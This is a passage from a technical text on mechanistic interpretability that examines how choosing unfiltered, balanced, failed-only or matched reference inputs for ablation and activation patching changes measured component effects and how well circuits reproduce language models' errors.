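An unfiltered reference set includes inputs from the task whether or not the model gets them right. Researchers can use it to measure how much the model relies on what a component does on a particular input, compared with what the component does across the whole task, including the failures. They can build the set without knowing the right answers, and it avoids the selection effects of keeping only the inputs the model gets right.

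Keeping the failed inputs makes it harder to compare two tasks or two models, because the measured effect depends on the failure rate as well as on the component. For head A in the earlier example (+2 logits on successes, −1 on failures), ablation on a success lowered the margin by $3q$, where $q$ is the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B failed 261 of 1,188 questions on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the science exam collection. That is 22%, compared with 40% on ARC-Challenge. If Gemma contained a head like A, its measured effect would be 0.66 logits on the easy questions and 1.21 on the hard ones. A researcher might conclude that the model relies on the head almost twice as much for hard questions, although the head adds the same 2 logits to every success in both sets.

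The remedy is to compare the tasks at the same failure rate, much as demographers adjust for age before comparing death rates between countries. For resample ablation, this only requires reweighting the existing runs. Mean ablation requires computing new means and running the model again.

### The balanced reference

In an outcome-balanced reference, each kind of outcome has a fixed share, usually an equal one. With two outcomes in equal shares, the mean is halfway between the component's average on successes and its average on failures. For head A that midpoint is 0.5, so ablating the head on a success lowers the margin by 1.5 whatever the task's failure rate. This makes the comparison between tasks fair, but the effect is now measured against a mix of inputs that the model doesn't meet in practice.

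Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, balanced their reference set by whether the model's answer was right and whether the model judged it correct. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. In a separate prompt, the model saw each question with its own answer and judged whether the answer was correct by replying Y or N. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers computed the ablation mean from 200 trials, 50 for each combination of right or wrong answer and Y or N verdict.

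The published rates show how far this departs from the natural mix.

| First answer | Verdict | Share of all trials | Expected in 200 random trials | In the balanced 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 74.0% | 148 | 50 |
| Right | No | 1.5% | 3 | 50 |
| Wrong | Yes | 16.7% | 33 | 50 |
| Wrong | No | 7.8% | 16 | 50 |

The share of trials in which the model rejects a right answer rises from about 1.5% to 25%. The share of wrong answers doubles, and "no" verdicts rise from 9% to 50%.

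The researchers balanced the set so that the mean would not favour either verdict. Suppose the activation at some token position adds 10 to the log ratio of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is about to accept an answer, and subtracts 10 when it is about to reject one. Under the natural mix, the mean would add 8.1. Ablating the position on an accepted answer would then lower the log ratio by only 1.9, compared with 10 under the balanced mean, and a position that largely decides the verdict would look unimportant.

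Balancing only the numbers of right and wrong answers would not have fixed this. In a set with equal numbers of each, 83% of the verdicts would still be "yes", and the mean in this example would add 6.6. Balancing on a label removes only the skew that comes with that label. For example, a multiple-choice reference set with equal numbers of successes and failures can still be skewed towards the letter the model picks most often.

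Kumaran and colleagues warn that a balanced mean isn't a neutral state either. They compare it to averaging the word vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which doesn't produce a vector for "mediocre". Similarly, the average of activations from accepted and rejected answers may not represent moderate confidence.

Their results bear this out. They replaced the residual stream at one token position and one layer at a time, on 1,000 trials outside the reference set. To measure error detection, they used a standard statistic,

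$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of right answers the model accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A value of zero means that the verdict is unrelated to whether the answer was right. Without ablation, $d'$ was 1.20.

Ablating the last token of the answer at layer 22 lowered $d'$ to −0.21. Ablating the newline just after the answer changed $d'$ by at most 0.06 at any layer. But when the researchers ablated both positions at layer 27, $d'$ was 0.31, compared with 0.82 for the answer token alone. In another experiment, they corrupted the answer tokens and restored only the newline's normal activation, which recovered about 74% of the lost error detection. The newline therefore carries a useful signal, but ablating the newline alone doesn't reveal it because the answer token carries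 it too. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

The balanced mean can't count as neutral, because ablating with it pushes the model towards "no". The log ratio averaged 14.2 in the intact model, strongly in favour of "yes". Ablating the last answer token at layer 24 lowered it by 20.3, to about −6.1, or odds of roughly 450 to 1 in favour of "no". A neutral replacement would have brought it close to zero, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Perhaps the model answers "no" because an average over 200 unrelated answers doesn't resemble an answer to anything, but the experiment doesn't test this.

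A constant push towards "no" affects $d'$ less than it affects the log ratio. In the textbook model behind the statistic, this push lowers the acceptance rates of both right and wrong answers but leaves $d'$ unchanged. The conclusions about error detection are therefore probably less sensitive to the choice of mean than the log ratios are. The study did not compare its balanced mean with an unfiltered one, so the effect of balancing is unknown.

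Balancing is hardest to defend when one outcome is very rare. At the published rates, only about 110 of the 7,227 trials are right answers that the model rejected, yet they supply a quarter of the balanced mean. Balancing also gives scoring mistakes more weight. GPT-4o, which marked the answers, may sometimes have marked a wrong answer as right. If it did so on 1% of trials, and Gemma rejected those answers at its usual rate of 32%, the mistakes would make up about a fifth of the "right but rejected" group. These mistakes would be 0.3% of an unfiltered reference but 5% of the balanced one.

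### The failed-only reference

A failed-only reference contains only inputs the model got wrong. Applying it to an input the model got right tests what would happen if the component behaved as it does when the model fails. This is a natural way to look for the source of errors, but when Zhang and colleagues took replacement values from errors on IOI, simply shifting the output towards the subject's name did at least as well.

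The first difficulty is that failures aren't all alike. Kumaran and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the activations at the newline after the answer. Given two wrong answers, one that the model would later accept and one that it would reject, a probe ranked the pair correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the analysis. The newline comes before the instruction to verify, so this difference exists when the model has read only the question and the answer.

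A mean over only Gemma's failed inputs would combine two distinguishable kinds of activation, about 68% from errors the model misses and 32% from errors it detects. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which accepted 50.4% of its wrong answers, the mix would be about even. Sorting the failures by the probability the model gave its own answer wouldn't separate the two kinds, because that probability predicted the verdict on wrong answers barely better than chance. However, the probes also worked at later positions where ablation had no effect, so the model doesn't always use a difference that a probe can find.

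A harder problem is that a failed run can contain what the model needed to succeed. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,319 school maths problems. The model got 84.6% right when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 8.7% when it had to give just the answer. They then copied the activation of a single token at a single layer from the written solution into the answer-only run on the same problem, and let the model continue.

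For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of these copies led to the right answer. The written solution was wrong on about 200 problems, and for all except six of them, copying some activation from the wrong solution still produced the right answer. These results are less impressive than they sound because each problem allowed many attempts, about 1,600 for a solution of 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length as the successful activations also gave the right answer 20.7% of the time, so disturbance alone accounts for some of the repairs. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the correct one had the higher share of successful copies 82% of the time.

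Even so, like the parentheses experiments, the result indicates that an activation from a failed run isn't necessarily faulty. Ablation usually takes the replacement activation from a different problem. If that activation is sound, any harm comes from its mismatch with the current input, which an activation from a successful run would also have caused.

### Crossing test inputs with donors

The section on resampling described four effects, one for each combination of correct or failed test input and correct or failed donor. Comparing them can separate harm due to the donor's failure from harm due to the mismatch. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this design in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, with confidence in place of correctness. They copied the activation at the newline after an answer between trials on which Gemma 3 27B had reported high or low confidence. Copying from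 a trial with the same confidence level showed how much any foreign activation disturbs the report. Copying from a trial with the opposite level moved the reported confidence towards the donor's by more than this disturbance could explain.

For correctness, write $E_{\text{ok,fail}}$ for the average effect on correct test inputs with failed donors, and likewise for the other cells, with the test input always first. Two differences then matter:

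$$\text{cost of a failed donor} = E_{\text{ok,ok}} - E_{\text{ok,fail}},$$

$$\text{gain from a correct donor} = E_{\text{fail,ok}} - E_{\text{fail,fail}}.$$

The three invented heads show what these can and can't reveal. (Head B contributes 1.5 on any test input and averages 0.5 over the donors. Head C contributes nothing on successes and −3 on failures.)

| Test input and donor | Head A | Head B | Head C |
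|---|---|---|---|
| Correct test input, correct donor | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct test input, failed donor | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Failed test input, correct donor | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| Failed test input, failed donor | 0 | −1 | 0 |

When the model gets both the test input and the donor input right, any effect comes from ordinary deletion and spoofing. The spoofing can be large. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies prompts that give a word a new meaning, taking one activation from a different item instead of the same item lowered the right answer's logit by a further 6.3 to 15.1. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) reports that on one type of question, resampling a shared signal from another case reduced the number of correct answers by 8 to 76, while mean and zero ablation changed it by −14 to +17.

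When the model gets the test input right but the donor input wrong, the effect includes the same mismatch as in the first cell, plus any difference between the component's behaviour on failures and on successes. Only the excess over the first cell's effect is attributed to the donor's failure. For head B that excess is zero, even though inserting a failed donor's value lowers the margin.

When the model gets the test input wrong and the donor input right, swapping in the donor's activation can correct the output by raising the margin above zero. This doesn't show that the replaced component caused the failure, because it may have been working. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the margin on a failed input while the rest of the model subtracts 1.5. A correct donor whose head adds 2 logits would move the margin from −0.5 to 0.5, although the failure came from the rest of the model. If the margin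 starts just below zero, almost any small increase will make it positive.

Pairing a failed test input with a failed donor is the control for repairs made with correct donors. If failed donors repair as many runs as correct ones, the repair did not depend on the donor's success. The ablation may simply have removed a harmful value specific to the test input.

Heads A and C have identical effects in all four cells, although A helps on successes and C hurts on failures. Their outputs differ by 2 logits on every input, and copying activations between inputs can't reveal a constant difference. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a value from outside the reference set, such as zero. Setting each head to zero on a success would remove 2 logits for A and change nothing for C.

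Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, measured three of the four cells on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. With random sampling, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes correctly with Naypyidaw and sometimes wrongly with Yangon, the former capital. Akarlar copied the residual stream at one layer between right and wrong runs on eight prompts with mixed answers like these, three times each.

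| Test run | Correct donor | Failed donor |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Not measured | 87.5% became wrong |
| Wrong | 33.3% became right | 12.5% became right |

A correct donor from a different prompt repaired 12.5% of the wrong runs, close to the 10.4% of fresh samples that were right with no copying. This suggests that a correct donor repairs a failed run only if it comes from the same prompt. But the main cells had only 24 trials each, so 33.3% is eight runs and 12.5% is three. The headline figures are also the best of 28 layers, and Akarlar calls them exploratory. When other parts of the study repeated the copy at layer 20, around 60% of right runs became wrong, down from 87.5%.

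Akarlar concludes that hallucination is easy to enter and hard to leave. That is difficult to judge without the missing cell, which would show how many correct runs go wrong after receiving an activation from another correct run. The low success rate of fresh samples suggests that correct answers on these prompts were already fragile.

Counts of changed answers are also a poor way to compare damage with repair, because they depend on each run's starting margin. A change of 1 logit can repair a failure with a margin of −0.5 but can't break a success with a margin of 3.5. Comparing changes in the margin avoids this problem. If a donor's value adds the same amount to the margin on every test input, a failed donor lowers the margin by as much as a correct one raises it, as happens for heads A and C. A difference between these amounts would show that later layers respond differently on successes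 and failures.

### Matching donors on template or answer

The four-cell comparison assumes that correct and failed donors differ mainly in their outcome. If most failures come from two or three templates, the comparison is partly between templates. Pairing each failed donor with a correct one built on the same template avoids this.

Matching on the answer is more complicated because a failed donor has two answers, the right one and the one the model chose. Suppose the right letter was B and the model chose A. In a correct donor the right letter and the chosen letter are the same, so it can match the failed donor's right letter, B, or its chosen letter, A, but not both.

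Matching donors by the right letter excludes a different explanation from matching them by the chosen letter. If a component supports whichever letter the model chooses, its output will differ between donors that share the right letter, but not between donors that share the chosen one. A component that tracks the right letter regardless of the model's choice will show the opposite pattern. Running both comparisons would help with cases like the sign errors, where successes and failures had different right answers.

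Whether to match donors to the test input is a separate decision. A donor with the same answer as the test input preserves the component's support for that answer, which helps when testing what else the component conveys. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) includes pairs of arithmetic problems with the same final answer, so that a copied activation can't appear to carry an intermediate value just because it carries the answer.

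The opposite approach keeps the structure and changes the content. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donors that follow the same rule as the test prompt but share none of its tokens, so any repair must come from something independent of the specific words. As a second control, it copies activations into an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. Applying the first control to IOI would show whether a correct donor repairs a failure through a general signal to avoid the repeated name.

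The closest possible match is another run on the same prompt. Akarlar's *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) gets pairs of runs by switching a model's reasoning mode on and off rather than by random sampling, then copies activations from the run that met an instruction into the one that didn't. Most ablation studies can't do this because they run the model once on a fixed prompt, and repeating that run would give the same activations and outcome.

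Matching also quickly reduces the number of failed inputs available as donors. The 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts average about 59 per template. If a researcher also matched on the right name, from a list of 100, there would be fewer than one failed donor per combination on average. ARC-Challenge leaves more failures to draw from. Gemma-2 2B got 430 of the 1,119 questions in the circuit-search set wrong, which is more than 100 failures per answer letter if the right answers are spread evenly.

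## What experiments show about replacements and model errors

Zhang and colleagues directly tested the use of reference inputs that the model gets wrong, whereas much of the case for and against it rests on algebra and hypothetical heads. They took replacement values from such inputs and checked whether a circuit then repeated more of the model's errors on them. They ran this test while working on a different problem, which is that circuits often reproduce a model's right answers but not its wrong ones.

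### Scoring a circuit on the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues sorted the test prompts by whether the full model got them right. They then replaced everything outside a circuit and compared the circuit's answer with the model's. Agreement on successes is the share of correctly answered prompts on which the two match, and error agreement is the share of failed prompts on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

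If the model answers "John" where "Mary" is right, a circuit that answers "Mary" does the task better than the model but counts as disagreeing with it. On Docstring and ARC, a wrong answer different from the model's also counts as a disagreement. IOI has only one possible wrong answer, so error agreement there is how often the circuit is also wrong when the model is wrong.

For IOI, they tested the 26 heads that Wang's group published and circuits from three automated methods: ACDC; EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters; and Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to switch off. All three methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes.

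| Task and circuit | Replacement | Agreement on successes | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 published heads | Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, 26 published heads | Resampled | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Mean | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Resampled | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Docstring, 8 published heads | Mean | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, 8 published heads | Resampled | 47.2% | 38.9% |
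| Docstring, EAP-IG | Mean | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Resampled | 66.3% | 66.3% |

With mean replacements, the published IOI heads scored 95.6% on faithfulness but reproduced fewer than one in six of the model's errors. This mismatch doesn't show in the average margin because the model fails on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits match a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones. Gemma-2 2B incorrectly answered about 38% of the questions used to find its circuits for ARC-Challenge, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

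For IOI, the replacement values in the table came from ABC prompts, which have no right answer, so the results can't show what happens when the model gets a donor wrong. On ARC, each donor does have a right answer, because it is the same question with numbers in place of letters. Based on the accuracy Mueller's group measured, Gemma gets about 38% of these donors wrong. It probably tends to miss the same questions in both formats, in which case the test inputs it gets wrong would mostly receive values from donors it also gets wrong. Some of the 54.4% could then come from mistakes carried over from the donors. Splitting the existing runs by whether Gemma answered the donor correctly would test this, but the paper doesn't report that split.

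### Why resampling repeats more errors

On the published IOI circuit, switching from means to resampled values raised error agreement from 15.2% to 40.6%, but the improvement looks smaller once the new errors are counted. The figures below apply the published rates to all 100,000 test prompts.

| Circuit's wrong answers | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|
| On the 884 prompts the model got wrong | 134 | 359 |
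| On the 99,116 prompts the model got right | About 500 | About 8,700 |

Resampling repeats 225 more of the model's errors than mean ablation does, but adds about 8,200 errors the model never made. About a fifth of the circuit's wrong answers under mean ablation are also the model's, compared with only 4% under resampling.

The statistic $d'$, which Kumaran and colleagues used to measure error detection, helps distinguish a circuit that matches the model better from one that is just wrong more often. Here $H$ is the share of the model's successes on which the circuit picks the right name, and $F$ is the share of the model's errors on which the circuit picks the right name. A high $d'$ means that the circuit tends to err on the same prompts as the model. As with Gemma's verdicts, shifting the circuit toward or away from the right name by the same amount on every prompt leaves $d'$ unchanged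 in the textbook model.

$d'$, calculated from the published rates, is about 1.5 under mean ablation and 1.1 under resampling. By this measure, the resampled circuit follows the model's pattern of errors less closely, although it repeats more of them. The difference is probably due to noise, because each prompt received values from one random ABC donor, which could raise or lower the margin. Some small margins would have crossed zero by chance.

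The results with Li and Janson's optimal constants fit this account. With the published heads, these constants gave almost 100% agreement on the model's successes but only 10.0% on its errors. A replacement that does less harm can therefore lower agreement on errors, because the circuit gives the right name more often, even when the model gives a wrong one.

On Docstring, resampling lowered the published circuit's agreement with the model by about 30 points on inputs the model gets right and raised it by only 3 points on inputs the model gets wrong. The gap between the two scores shrank from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because the circuit got worse at reproducing the model's right answers. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if both scores are high.

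The EAP-IG circuit for Docstring is an exception. With mean replacements, it repeated 69.4% of the model's errors, slightly more than the 65.6% of successes it matched. Each Docstring prompt has 13 possible wrong answers, so a circuit that merely failed often would be unlikely to repeat so many of the model's errors. The pattern depends on the replacement rule, however, because with optimal constants the same circuit matched 89.9% of successes and 60.0% of errors.

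### Comparing errors with equally narrow successes

Low error agreement might also reflect low confidence, since many of the model's errors may be near-ties between its top two answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by margin matching. They paired each error with a different success whose logit gap between the top two answers was within 0.1 of the error's gap. This retained 805 of the 884 IOI errors and all but two of the 3,536 Docstring errors.

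| Task and circuit | Replacement | Gap on all prompts (points) | Gap after matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 published heads | Mean | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| IOI, 26 published heads | Resampled | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Mean | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Resampled | 46.4 | 21.6 |
| Docstring, 8 published heads | Mean | 41.3 | 37.1 |
| Docstring, 8 published heads | Resampled | 8.2 | 4.4 |
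| Docstring, EAP-IG | Mean | −3.8 | −12.6 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Resampled | 0.0 | −9.0 |

Confidence explains little of the gap for the published IOI circuit under mean ablation, but more than a third of it under resampling, which is what we would expect if random donors mostly change answers the model gave with low confidence.

After matching, the resampled circuit picked the right name on 71.3% of the model's successes and on 60.0% of its errors. So when the model only slightly favoured one name, the circuit's choice was a poor predictor of which one. These rates give a $d'$ of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 under mean ablation.

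Results on ARC were mixed. The Llama-3.1 8B circuit for ARC-Challenge described earlier agreed with 54.9% of the model's errors and 46.7% of its successes with similar margins, so low confidence could explain the entire original gap. Gemma's ARC-Easy circuits containing 5%, 10% or 20% of the connections still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching. For subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors could be matched to a success with a similar margin, too few to draw a conclusion.

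### Replacement values taken from errors

Zhang and colleagues then tried to raise error agreement on IOI with what they call error-conditioned replacements, both as means and as resampled values. In both cases the circuit repeated more of the model's errors. The paper reports only the direction of the change and doesn't describe how the researchers selected the donors. This matters because the usual ABC donors have no right answer, so it isn't clear what conditioning them on errors would mean.

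On its own, the result seems to support the idea that activations from failed inputs carry the faulty mechanism with them. But the researchers also ran a control that changed only the circuit's output. If $m_C(x)$ is the circuit's margin on prompt $x$, adding $b$ logits to the subject's name gives

$$m'_C(x) = m_C(x) - b.$$

The circuit's answer then changes from the right name to the wrong one wherever its margin was between 0 and $b$. When $b$ was chosen so that agreement on successes fell about as much as with the error-conditioned values, the shift repeated at least as many of the model's errors as those values did.

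The shift is the same on every prompt. It restores no attention head and contains no information about why the model got a particular sentence wrong. A replacement that restored the faulty mechanism should outperform the shift, because the mechanism would favour the wrong name mainly on the prompts where the model goes wrong. The error-conditioned values did no better than the shift. Their gain is therefore not evidence that they restored the mechanism, since a general push towards the subject would be enough to produce it.

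The control has a small advantage because the researchers set $b$ using the same successes on which they evaluated the circuit, so they could match the performance loss more closely than with separate data. But fitting a single number leaves little room for overfitting, and they didn't tune $b$ on the errors.

The failed inputs may still have had an effect. If they share a weak signal for avoiding the repeated name, as the traced errors suggest, their mean could push the model's answer towards the subject on every test prompt, much as the control does. Values taken from errors could then distort a measured effect without reproducing the cause of any particular error. The published result is compatible with this, but without details of how the inputs were selected, we can't rule out that some of the change came from other differences between the error-conditioned values and the usual ones.

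IOI is also an easy task for the control, because the model's errors all consist of picking the subject. A strong enough push in one direction can therefore repeat any of them. On Docstring, the wrong answers differ from prompt to prompt, so a constant push towards one argument name couldn't match them all. Docstring would be a harder test for error-conditioned replacements, but the paper reports the experiment only for IOI.

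### Restoring the heads that the circuit left out

A different intervention did beat the output shift. Zhang and colleagues started with the published IOI circuit and restored the outputs of omitted heads at particular token positions. Their search covered 3,574 possible additions, rewarding agreement on errors and penalising large additions and any substantial loss of agreement on successes. The final circuit included 63 of these additions.

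The model got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. The original circuit repeated 32 of those errors and the larger one repeated 169. On the prompts the model got right, the larger circuit matched the model on 106 fewer than the original did. In the table below, $d'$ is again calculated from the published rates.

| IOI circuit | Replacement | Agreement on successes | Error agreement | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
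| Published heads | Mean | 99.3% | 14.2% | 1.4 |
| Published heads with a constant output shift | Mean | 98.9% | 20.4% | 1.5 |
| Published heads plus 63 restored outputs | Mean | 98.9% | 75.1% | 3.0 |
| Published heads | Resampled | 91.4% | 40.9% | 1.1 |
| Published heads plus 63 restored outputs | Resampled | 97.7% | 60.9% | 2.3 |

The constant shift barely changed $d'$, while restoring the heads roughly doubled it. The resampled results support the same conclusion without a statistical model. Restoring the heads raised both agreement on successes and error agreement, and a push towards the wrong name can't raise both.

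Part of the gain comes from replacing less of the model. Random additions with a similar structure gave error agreement between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. The selected additions did much better, but the search had used other prompts to find outputs that repeat errors. The selected additions also enlarged the circuit from 26 head positions to 89. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on successes fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set for the search.

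They also traced how the restored heads produced the 137 additional errors. In the original circuit, they replaced only the S-Inhibition Heads' signal to the Name Movers with the signal from the larger circuit. That was enough to produce the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

Much of the altered signal depended on the object in the sentence. In one experiment, the researchers changed phrases such as "gave a bone to" into "gave a snack to", but only in the information that the added heads took from the object's position. This restored the right name on 107 prompts. With the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs held fixed, the same change no longer worked on 68 of them. A second route involved five first-layer heads that alter how later heads find the correct name. Changing that route alone reproduced 35 errors.

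These results help explain why error-conditioned replacements had no advantage over the shift. A restored head runs on the test prompt, so it can respond to the word "bone". The template's mean is the same for every object, and a donor's value usually reflects a different object. If an error depends on the details of the sentence where it occurs, values from other sentences the model got wrong are unlikely to recreate it.

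Changing the errors used in the search was less successful. In a separate experiment with ACDC on IOI, the researchers gave errors half the total weight in the circuit search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on successes fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because $d'$ rose only from 0.9 to 1.0, most of the gain on errors seems to reflect a stronger general preference for the subject. A search set of 500 errors and 500 successes did slightly better, with 44.2% agreement on errors, 91.4% on successes, and a $d'$ of 1.2.

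### How much the replacement rule matters

The effect of failed inputs is one part of a wider question, which is how far any result depends on the values a researcher inserts. In 2024, Miller and colleagues listed six choices involved in testing a circuit:

- the size of the units
- whether to replace whole units, connections or complete paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to remove a signal or restore it
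- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They listed zero, random noise, a mean and a value from another input as options for the replacement value, but didn't list whether the model answered that other input correctly. They concluded that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to these choices, and that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation.

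A later paper, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tests whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit. It covers six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. With circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers, there was hardly any difference. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

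Those figures come from zero ablation. Under mean ablation the differences were 1.6 and 36.1 points, so the conclusion was the same. Across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP layers and 0.86 for neurons.

This comparison offers some indirect evidence about failed inputs. Zero ablation uses no reference inputs, so its replacement values can't include failed computations. The means came from altered task prompts, which for ARC were the same questions with the options reordered. Gemma-2 2B answered 57% of the original ARC-Challenge questions correctly. If it did about as well on the reordered ones, the main conclusion held even though the model failed on more than 40% of the inputs in that reference set.

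That result is reassuring only about coarse conclusions. The two methods' results can correlate highly and still differ consistently, and removing a large circuit may ruin performance on a task whatever value replaces it. The study also didn't test resampling.

Rankings of individual heads can change more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* aimed to find the eight backup heads that Wang's group had identified in GPT-2 small, which become important when the three main Name Movers are missing. Its method, CoAx, measures how much the effect of ablating a head grows once those three are removed. The scores below give the chance that a random backup head ranks above a random non-backup head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

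| Ranking method | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth in effect after removing the Name Movers (CoAx) | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

CoAx worked well under all four replacement rules. For the random rules, the researchers drew one value per head and used it both with and without the Name Movers, so some of the harm specific to that value may have cancelled when they subtracted one effect from the other. The ordinary ranking varied more, from 0.603 to 0.753, which shows that the replacement rule can affect which heads look important.

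Failed inputs may have contributed little to this variation, because at the usual IOI failure rate GPT-2 small would get only about one of the 96 reference prompts wrong. None of the studies considered so far measured one component's effect on the same test inputs with both a correct-only and an unfiltered reference. The error-conditioned experiment comes closest, but it replaced everything outside a circuit at once and reported how often the circuit repeated errors.

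The choice of replacement can also change which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit under resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation by how closely its output distribution matched the full model's. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts.

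The table below shows the misranking rates for circuits from four automated search methods. The first row covers four tasks in ordinary language models, including IOI and Docstring. The second covers ten small models that other researchers had built to contain a known mechanism.

| Models | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language models | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Models with known mechanisms | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

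Resampling appears to be the safest choice, but the study's design favours it. Geng and colleagues also used resampling when they measured behaviour on the new prompts, so the score and the test used the same kind of replacement only in the first column. The study comes from the same group as the work on error agreement, so it isn't independent support for that work.

Misranking was common even when the score and the test both used resampling. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the circuit's own components. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals whose restoration reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

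Geng and colleagues allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and had chosen pairs whose misranking persisted across two sets of prompts, so 96% isn't an estimate of how often such repairs would work in general. Still, the repairs worked for 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling. The replacement values for those pairs came from real prompts, and Geng and colleagues argue that a value can be natural in its own prompt and still disrupt a circuit running on another. Their main results group the pairs by replacement rule, not by whether the model got the donor prompt right, so the results don't establish whether donor prompts the model gets wrong cause more misranking than those it gets right.
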